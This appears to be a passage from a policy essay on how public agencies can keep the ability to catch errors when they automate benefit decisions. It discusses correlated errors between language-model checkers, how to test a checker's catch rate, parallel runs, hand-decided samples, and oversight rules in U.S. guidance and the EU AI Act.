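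The second is when the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If a system gets 5% of cases wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of those, 0.5% of all decisions will be wrong and unnoticed. If the checker misses 60% because it tends to go wrong on the same cases, that rises to 3%. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but buying the checker from a different supplier does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. This matters less for a rule-based system like MiDAS, because a language model is unlikely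 to repeat a programmer's coding error, though it could if the agency gave it the same faulty instructions.

The third is when the decision depends on judgment. A model's calculation of an overpayment is easy to verify, but its verdict on whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency is harder to check, because skilled people may read the same file and disagree. Even the federal handbook for scoring unemployment decisions describes the process as partly subjective, and it calls for several reviewers to reconcile their scores. A model's verdict on intent could be as good as theirs, but an agency would have trouble proving it.

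### Who checks the checker

To trust an AI checker, an agency needs to know how many errors it misses, and general test scores are little help in estimating that. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents. They looked for tests that used realistic public-sector tasks that fit together as a process, and that reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy, but found none that met all their criteria. They used a language model to help sort the papers and had experts validate the method, which is roughly what an agency would need to do with an AI checker.

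An agency could also build its own test from its quality-control samples. Reviewers would decide a set of cases, withhold the answers from the checker's developers, and count how many of the wrong decisions the checker caught. If it caught 90 out of 100, the margin of error on that 90% catch rate would be about six percentage points. To find 100 wrong decisions, reviewers would have to go through about 1,000 files if one decision in ten is wrong, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred is. Planting errors in correct files is less work, but it tests only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

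So AI checkers could reduce the number of people an agency needs to search for errors, but it would still need some people to decide what the right answer is. These people must know both the benefit rules and the technology. In the German interviews, officials said that digital skills were scarce outside specialist units and that colleagues with heavy workloads saw new oversight duties as a burden.

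An AI checker does not by itself make managers act. Robodebt's managers could have ignored an automated alert as easily as they ignored their staff's warnings. Alerts that went automatically to an outside auditor would be harder for managers to suppress.

### Measures that keep the ability

One way for an agency to keep noticing errors as it automates is to run the old and new processes in parallel for a while, so that staff and software decide the same cases and somebody investigates each difference. Canada rejected a parallel run for its Phoenix pay system but now plans one for the replacement. A parallel run will not expose mistakes that staff and software share, and it is of little use if nobody has to act on the result. Australian officials compared averaged debts with manual ones before Robodebt, and went ahead despite the results. The agency should therefore specify in advance which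 result will stop the launch, and give the decision to someone outside the project.

Governments can delay cutting posts until checks show that the software works. Reviewers would need about 740 files from each group before a gap between a 5% and a 3% error rate exceeded the margin of error. Canada expected to save about C$70 million a year on pay staff, so another year's delay would have cost roughly that much, or about 3% of senators' later estimate of the unplanned cost of the Phoenix pay system. Keeping the advisors would not have prevented all of that unplanned cost, but preventing a small part of it would have made the delay worthwhile.

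Once the software is running, staff can keep deciding a random share of cases by hand, before they see its answer. This is partly a precaution against deskilling, on which the evidence is mixed. The cases also give recruits something to learn from, and they serve as a quality-control sample if a third person settles disagreements between staff and software. In an agency with 100,000 decisions a year, 1% would be 1,000 cases, enough to detect a fairly uncommon error. At half a day each, they would occupy between two and three full-time staff. If fifty people shared the work, each would decide only 20 cases a year, probably too few to stay in practice. It may be better to rotate a small group through the work, with each person deciding a couple of hundred.

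Legislators and regulators can also require agencies to keep competent people. On 1 October 2015, about two months after Michigan switched off its automated fraud decisions, the U.S. Department of Labor told every state that agency staff must make findings of fraud, because these involve judging credibility and intent. Its letter, *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation* (2015), also required states to verify computer matches independently. If a claimant's account conflicts with other information, staff must contact her again and let her respond. These last requirements may matter more than having an official make the decision, since Michigan's investigators had been following much the same rules as the software.

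The European Union's AI Act goes further on competence, requiring public bodies that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The system's makers must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for such systems.

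The Act probably would not cover systems like MiDAS, Robodebt and Phoenix, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The postponement could also create a staffing problem. An agency that automates its benefit decisions and dismisses its caseworkers now might have to look for competent overseers at the end of 2027 among people who have never decided a case.
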